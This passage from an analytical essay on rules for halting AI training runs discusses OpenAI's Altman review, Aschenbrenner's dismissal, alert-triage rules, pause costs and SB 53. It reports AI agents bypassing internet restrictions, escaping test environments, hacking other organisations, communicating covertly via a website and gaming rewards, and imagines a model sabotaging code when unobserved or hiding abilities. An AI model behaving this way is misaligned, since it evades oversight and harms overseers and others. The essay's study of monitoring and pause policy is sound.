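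However, the summary leaves open the most important question, which is whether Altman had misled the directors as they claimed. An investigator who had read 30,000 documents ought to have been able to say something about this. OpenAI published only that his conduct "did not mandate removal", which is a weak conclusion because a board can have good grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The finding that the directors had announced their real reasons shows only that they believed Altman was not candid, and they could have been mistaken.

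The finding about safety covers only why the directors acted, and Toner agreed that safety was not the reason. But distrust of a chief executive can itself be a safety problem, because colleagues can't rely on safety checks if he gives them false information about those checks. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes Murati's testimony that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she said no.

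### Why a summary was not enough

OpenAI never published a full report on the review. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, which relays an investigation by the New Yorker, says that six people involved thought the review seemed designed to limit transparency. *An OA update*, a forum post from the last weeks of the review, passed on a rumour that the lawyers were not offering witnesses confidentiality. Nobody has verified the rumour, but a review without confidentiality would miss evidence from anyone afraid of the person under investigation.

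Taylor and Summers also had a stake in the review's result. They had joined the board as part of the change that brought Altman back, and a finding that he had to go would have undone that change. After the review, they recommended that the board endorse his return, and he rejoined the board as well. They may have been fair, but their stake gave them more reason than most to let other people check the result.

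Toner and McCauley stood by their accusation after the review ended, responding that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable" (quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, 2024). Outsiders still had no way to judge the accusation.

OpenAI could have listed the main allegations and said which ones the evidence supported, without naming any witnesses. Because it didn't, no one can check a claim about its directors the way a reader of the Canadian gangway decision can check the claim that Patrick Jordan had a hidden agenda. An AI developer does have good reasons not to publish everything, since it has technical secrets to protect and witnesses speak more freely if their employer won't print their names.

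### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to keep very capable AI under control. He did not sign the staff letter supporting Altman. Woo and Palazzolo reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and said it was unclear what either man had leaked.

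He told his side in a podcast interview that June. In his account, as reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote a memo calling OpenAI's protection against theft by foreign governments and others "egregiously insufficient". He showed it to some colleagues and managers, most of whom found it helpful. After a serious security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of directors. He says that the company's leaders were angry that he had gone to the board, and that HR gave him a formal warning.

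The alleged leak was a separate document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which Aschenbrenner had written and sent to three outside researchers for comment. "That's the leak," he said, in a passage quoted by NDTV. He maintains that he had removed anything sensitive and that colleagues often shared documents in this way. OpenAI apparently objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He replied that the company had already published a similar timetable.

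Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him that the security memo was the reason it was firing him rather than just warning him. He also says a lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had been doing while the board was trying to remove Altman. If his account is accurate, the company was investigating his loyalties as well as his document.

OpenAI denies that it punished him for the memo. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying "We appreciate the concerns Leopold raised", but "this did not lead to his separation". The company also disputed his description of its security. In a fuller version of the statement, published by CryptoSlate, the spokesperson said that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. But in his account, the incident happened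 after he wrote a memo as an employee. The two accounts may describe different incidents, or one may be wrong.

In *OpenAI #8*, TheZvi took the allegations seriously but warned readers that they had heard only one side. That is still largely true, because OpenAI has denied the connection but has not published the document, the warning or its reasons for the dismissal. The written warning would be especially useful, because it should show whether the company objected to the memo or to something else the dismissed employee had done.

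### When a leak charge is a pretext

A company has to be able to punish leaks. Aschenbrenner's own memo was about the danger that somebody would steal OpenAI's secrets. But people in research companies share drafts, talk to friends at other companies and send files to the wrong address, so a manager who wants to get rid of a critic can often find a breach of the rules.

Good-faith immunity doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a company never punishes anyone for a sincere halt, but searches the messages of everyone who calls one and finds a reason to fire 20% of those employees, whether or not the danger was real. In the earlier model, an employee who would lose as much from dismissal as she would gain from a correct halt would need to be at least 20% sure of the danger before acting. That is more than fifty times the 0.36% at which the 24-hour halt was worthwhile.

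The best test of a leak charge is how the company treats people who did the same thing but never criticised it. If OpenAI's staff regularly sent similar documents to outsiders and kept their jobs, that would suggest a pretext. Izmailov's dismissal might be evidence that OpenAI fired people for leaks alone, but he had also spent time on the safety team, and the public doesn't know what he did.

Companies can make this comparison easier by handling disclosures and halts separately. The people who review a halt would decide whether the hazard was real and whether the person who called the halt was sincere, without considering the alleged leak. Different people, who don't report to the manager whose work was stopped, would handle the leak and give the same penalty they would give anyone else. They would need to know about the halt to watch for retaliation, but they could not treat it as a reason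 to dismiss someone who would otherwise get a warning. Calling a halt would not excuse a leak either, so nobody could protect themselves by stopping a run before leaking.

For doubtful cases, a company could borrow the Canadian rule that an employer must prove a punishment had nothing to do with a valid refusal. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI would have had trouble meeting that rule. The rule gives a leaker some reason to call a halt beforehand, but a company that has punished similar leaks consistently should be able to show that it is treating this one the same way.

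The rules also need to say who counts as an outsider. Directors are responsible for the company, so sending them a security memo is not a leak, even if it annoys managers. After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, which helps people who want to report a problem without stopping any work.

### Halts that give away secrets

A halt can reveal confidential information even if nobody means to leak. If an engineer stops a run because the model has found a way around the company's security, her explanation may reveal how to repeat it. Competitors and investors could also learn a lot just from hearing that a large run has stopped.

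A restricted halt record would reduce this risk. Everyone on the project would see a short notice with the time of the stop, the general type of hazard, the reviewer's name and the time of the next decision. Only the reviewers and a few others could open the file containing the test results and the name of the person who called the halt. If each person with access had a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 33% with 400 readers and about 1.2% with 12.

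Secrecy can also protect the company from embarrassment. In 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been using a German website as a message board, and wrote that the company appeared to know about this and never disclosed it, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). A restricted file would make it easier to conceal such incidents. The engineer should therefore keep a copy of her own statement inside the company's secure system, as a railway worker keeps a copy of her protest, and an independent body should hold another that managers can't alter. The system should also log who opens the file. Without a log, people would suspect the engineer if the contents reached a newspaper, and a manager could leak them himself to discredit her.

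### Halts as leverage

Someone might also call a halt to attract attention. News of a stopped run could bring in politicians, investors or staff at other companies before reviewers have looked at the evidence. Outside pressure can also help executives. In 2023, Microsoft's offer of jobs and the threat of a mass departure helped defeat OpenAI's board, so a company that worries about employees recruiting outsiders should also worry about its executives doing so.

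By September 2026, some AI workers were organising openly. The Irish Times described a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, that wants to help employees hold companies to their safety commitments. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, suggested that people who stayed in their jobs ask "how to use your leverage in staying". She did not propose using halts, and workers are entitled to press their employers for a slower pace. But employees who did use halts to slow the pace would not necessarily be acting in bad faith, because some sincerely believe that all training of more powerful models is dangerous.

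A right to halt runs can't settle that disagreement. Someone with a broad objection could honestly stop every run, and a reviewer would have nothing new to examine after the first. Companies should require each halt to rest on something particular to the run, such as a test result, a missing check or an unexpected action by the model. An employee with a broader objection needs another way to raise it without losing her job.

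### The reaction to Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he found the company's safety efforts sincere but concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

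Within a day or two, commentators were asking who was backing Coxon. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, collected their suspicions. Coxon had arranged an exclusive interview with the Wall Street Journal. Three well-known campaigners on AI risk had shared his post within 15 minutes, and in 2022 he had received a $20,000 scholarship from a foundation linked to a donor who funds campaigns for AI regulation. One commentator called it the start of a "well-funded PR operation". When a television interviewer asked, Coxon denied having worked with any third parties.

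This is weak evidence of a staged campaign. Someone who had worried about AI for years might well apply for a scholarship from a foundation with the same concerns, and campaigners would naturally share his post. The interview shows that he planned his announcement, but people plan sincere announcements too. Even Townhall conceded that none of this necessarily disproved what he said.

Its point about Coxon's experience was fairer, because he had reportedly spent less than two months at Anthropic, which limits what he could have learned about the company. That would matter a great deal if he had described an incident that nobody else saw. But one of his main claims was that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone, which his colleagues could confirm or deny. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who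 leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct. Another employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Their agreement doesn't prove that the danger is real, but it is much better evidence of what they believe than a list of the people who shared his post.

Townhall mentioned that Anthropic staff had supported Coxon, then suggested that AI companies use warnings about AI as a marketing tactic. By that reasoning, any insider's warning can be dismissed, either as activism if it comes from a critic or as advertising if it comes from a company. Someone reviewing a halt could reason the same way, particularly if she already knows which faction the engineer belongs to, so she should examine the logs before she learns this.

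## Rules for pausing AI runs in 2026

When a monitoring program raises an alarm, reviewers can go straight to the logs, because they don't have to ask whether someone raised it to hurt a rival in the company or to gain from a delay. OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) sets out what staff should do after such an alarm.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

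If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule covers OpenAI's most capable models when they have tools, such as the ability to run code. It applies during tests and reinforcement learning, a stage of training where a model learns by trial and error. For Astra, a new model that OpenAI thought might be capable of very serious cyberattacks, it applies to any use with tools.

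OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on continuing. Suppose an alert shows an agent contacting an unfamiliar server. After half an hour, the reviewers think there is an 80% chance that it was fetching a routine software update, but they can't find the update. They should pause the agent, because 80% is not conclusive. If the company instead required proof of danger before a pause, the agent could carry on. When reviewers have more alerts than they can handle, the unchecked work should stop under OpenAI's rule but would continue under the other.

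OpenAI didn't define "conclusively", but the earlier threshold formula gives a rough idea of what it should mean. At $150,000 an hour, a four-hour pause costs $600,000, which is worth paying to avoid a $1 billion loss if the probability of danger exceeds 0.06%, so reviewers should be 99.94% sure an alert is harmless before they dismiss it. Because nobody can judge probabilities that finely, a more practical standard would be to require a specific harmless explanation and evidence that confirms it, such as a record of the software update.

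The activity continues while the teams investigate. OpenAI also aims to send each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity, so about an hour may pass before anyone has to stop it. On the railways, by contrast, a worker can refuse an order before getting a second officer's opinion.

Anthropic also stops first when it tests its models' hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's software blocks an apparent attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. This is practical because evaluators run such tests thousands of times, so losing one matters little. Stopping a whole training run is far more disruptive, which is a reason to check first. But a model that is already attacking someone else's computers could do a lot of harm in an hour.

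OpenAI's post doesn't specify what happens if the three teams disagree. Under a literal reading, teams that disagree have not conclusively determined anything, so they should pause, and one dissenting reviewer could stop a run. That would come close to an individual right to halt, though only for reviewers and only after a monitor had raised an alert. In practice, her colleagues might outvote her. The post also doesn't name anyone who can restart the work, whereas offshore operators must assign that decision to one person in advance.

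### A stop that took two and a half hours

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI published the rule, an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

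That is five times the 30-minute limit. The newspaper's account doesn't give the alert's priority, so it's unclear whether the limit applied. Still, a reviewer had seen the alert, so the delay came after the monitor had raised it.

Some confusion is likely when people and software share the job of stopping a run. In its August post, OpenAI expected teams to pause the activity, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the same rule as an automatic pause. If reviewers were also unsure who should act, they may have waited for the software. One way to avoid this is to have the software stop the run at the deadline unless a named reviewer has recorded a harmless explanation, so that the run stops even if everyone is confused.

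### What needless pauses would cost

The cost of OpenAI's rule depends mostly on how many false alerts reviewers fail to clear in time. As an invented example, suppose monitors raise 200 highest-priority alerts, of which one is real. If reviewers clear 90% of the 199 false alerts within 30 minutes, the rest cause about 20 needless pauses. If each pause lasts four hours and an idle hour costs $150,000, the needless pauses cost about $12 million for the one real case caught.

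Better review changes the figure a great deal:

| False alerts cleared in time | Needless pauses | Cost per real case caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 199 | $119 million |
| 80% | About 40 | $24 million |
| 90% | About 20 | $12 million |
| 95% | About 10 | $6 million |
| 99% | About 2 | $1.2 million |

Shorter pauses also lower the cost, from $12 million to $3 million if reviewers still clear 90% in time but settle the rest after one hour instead of four.

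Including the pause for the real alert, the total at 90% is about $12.5 million. The rule is worth its cost if catching the real case prevents more harm than that, and a $1 billion disaster would be 80 times as much. Pausing for every alert without review would cost about $120 million, still far less than the disaster.

The example depends heavily on how rare real cases are. If only one alert in 2,000 were real, reviewers who dismissed 90% of the false alerts would still leave about 200 needless pauses, costing $120 million.

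Reviewers who clear more alerts may also dismiss a real one. Clearing 95% of alerts instead of 90% saves $6 million. But if reviewers rush to do this, and their chance of dismissing a real danger that would cost $1 billion rises by more than 0.6 percentage points, the company can expect to lose more than it saves.

Anthropic uses automatic checks to find faults in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. It found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from these checks as false positives, leaving flawed environments in training for too long. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It didn't publish the number of wrong dismissals, and the warnings were not emergency alerts. But reviewers with only 30 minutes, and an expensive run depending on their answer, have even more reason to accept a convenient explanation.

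Anyone who wanted to redo the calculation for OpenAI would need to know:

- how many highest-priority alerts its monitors raise, and what share are real
- how many false alerts reviewers clear within 30 minutes
- how long the resulting pauses last
- how often reviewers dismiss an alert that was real

OpenAI's August post contains none of these figures. The last figure would be hard even for OpenAI to obtain, because a real alert that reviewers dismiss looks just like a false one until something goes wrong. The company could estimate it by having other people recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

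According to the post, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference being monitored. (Inference is running a model, as opposed to adjusting it during training.) If this applied to the whole $150,000 an hour, monitoring would cost $30,000 an hour, or about $5 million a week. That is probably too high for a training run, since only part of the computing is inference. At that rate, the 20 needless pauses would cost as much as 17 days of monitoring. If 200 alerts take a year to accumulate, the pauses would cost far less than the monitoring.

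### How long the pauses lasted

The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 lasted much longer than four hours. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the length of its summer pause, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the September pause.

| When | Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
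| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments used in training | About a month |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
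| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks |

These pauses were long because the companies were rebuilding their security, not just checking one alarm. Neither company stopped everything. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI examined its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems, and continued smaller-scale training while keeping the largest planned run on hold.

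OpenAI restarted that large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place. Less than a month later, it stopped work on its most capable models again. It had evidently overestimated its safeguards in August, though the new monitoring did produce an alert. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found.

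A pause can also become permanent. OpenAI decided never to resume training the model from the September incident. Anthropic lost much less in February. After it saw a model learning to earn rewards without doing its assigned tasks, it discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. At $150,000 an hour, three days of computing would cost $10.8 million.

### What the pauses cost

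Neither company gave a total cost for its pauses. OpenAI described "great cost and delays to frontier research". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The only published estimate related to the cost of a pause covers OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and excludes the pause itself. Experts thought the company had spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing for the investigation, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. In the earlier example of a training run, two idle weeks would cost $50.4 million. A company would lose less if it could give the chips other work, but it might lose more if a late release sent customers to a rival.

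Anthropic also lost staff time for product work. In the spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return to their old work.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its November training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that a stock index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy.

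Amodei said the extra time had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Most of these could be trivial, so the number doesn't show how much safer the company became. The April freeze gives a clearer idea of what people can find when work stops. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the training environments it was using, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing them.

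### Who decided

In September OpenAI said that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy" its systems, according to Fortune (2026). The posts announcing OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses describe the pauses as company decisions. Neither post mentions an engineer calling a halt or names the person who made the final decision.

Anthropic's security team came closest to having a right to halt runs. In early April it led a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. This gave one team considerable power, but it isn't the same as letting any staff member stop a run.

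More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. Nolan reported that some people in the industry saw the summer pauses as a direct result of the letter. It may have made it easier for executives to accept a delay, but both companies that paused would have had strong reasons to do so without it. They had just learned that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they used the time to improve isolation and monitoring.

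Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about Anthropic's November delay, because nobody outside the company had seen the original start date and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The writer still accepted that there had been a delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

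Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that pacing should mean giving a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A flexible pause makes sense for a specific fault, since nobody knows beforehand how long a repair will take. But it lets a company under commercial pressure decide whether it has met its own standard. Outsiders can check a fixed wait more easily, though it may end before anyone knows whether the model is safe.

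### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the wait is experimental. The wait is meant to keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on its successor.

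In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping AI development altogether but argued that developers should "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one his company, Anthropic, adopted, and said Anthropic might lengthen its own over time. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. As Tech Trenches objected, Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work, and much research on how models behave could plausibly be classified either way.

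Nobody has reported how the wait works in practice, but it should make some halts unnecessary. Suppose an engineer suspects on day 3 that the new model inserts faults into code when it detects no sign that anyone is checking, and she needs ten days of tests to find out. Her colleagues can't yet use the model for capability research, so she can raise the objection without stopping their work and have an answer on day 13. She doesn't need to show that the danger is urgent, and nobody is likely to resent her for a delay that would have happened anyway. A rival trying to delay the research would gain nothing by inventing the same objection.

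But if she first notices the problem on day 10, the tests will run until day 20. Someone then has to decide whether to extend the wait by six days or start the research without the results. An extension is itself a halt, and a person acting in bad faith could save an objection for the last day to get one. The company could ask for objections in the first few days, as long as it still accepts late ones that are based on new evidence.

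A longer wait would leave time for slower tests, but it would still cover only some activities. If the engineer thinks the model is dangerous even in safety research, or that a separate training run has gone wrong, she needs a way to stop that work.

### When a person raises the alarm

In the example of the 200 alerts, 20 of the 21 pauses were needless, but the monitor was still well worth having. An engineer with the same record would soon be known for raising false alarms. The company can make a monitor less sensitive and test the new setting on old logs to see which real problems it would miss. If managers make the engineer feel foolish, she will also raise fewer alarms, but they won't know which ones she has kept to herself.

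A company that relied only on monitors would avoid these problems, but it would also miss some dangers, because engineers can notice things that nobody thought to build a monitor for. With no monitor to consult, the company will often find engineers' claims harder to check in 30 minutes.

This makes it risky to apply OpenAI's rule to people unchanged. Someone acting in bad faith could choose a claim that nobody can disprove in half an hour, such as that a model is hiding its abilities, and be certain of a pause. If the company demanded proof of danger from people but not from monitors, an honest engineer with early signs of a serious problem would have to wait until she could prove it. A tiered halt would give reviewers time to look for better evidence with less disruption.

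If reviewers can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, their doubt is a reason to pause the run, but not to punish the engineer who called for the pause. If they still can't tell a week later, they haven't shown that she was lying.

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, protects AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the authorities, or certain people within the company, about a catastrophic danger if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information reveals one. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which requires only a good-faith belief. A knowingly false report meets neither standard. An employee who is sincere but has little evidence can use the channel, though she may not qualify for the protection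 against retaliation.

Under SB 53, if an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for a legitimate reason. Canadian employers bear a similar burden after a valid work refusal. But SB 53 protects employees only for disclosing information, not for stopping work. If an engineer reports a danger and also pauses the run, her employer could argue that it punished her only for the pause.
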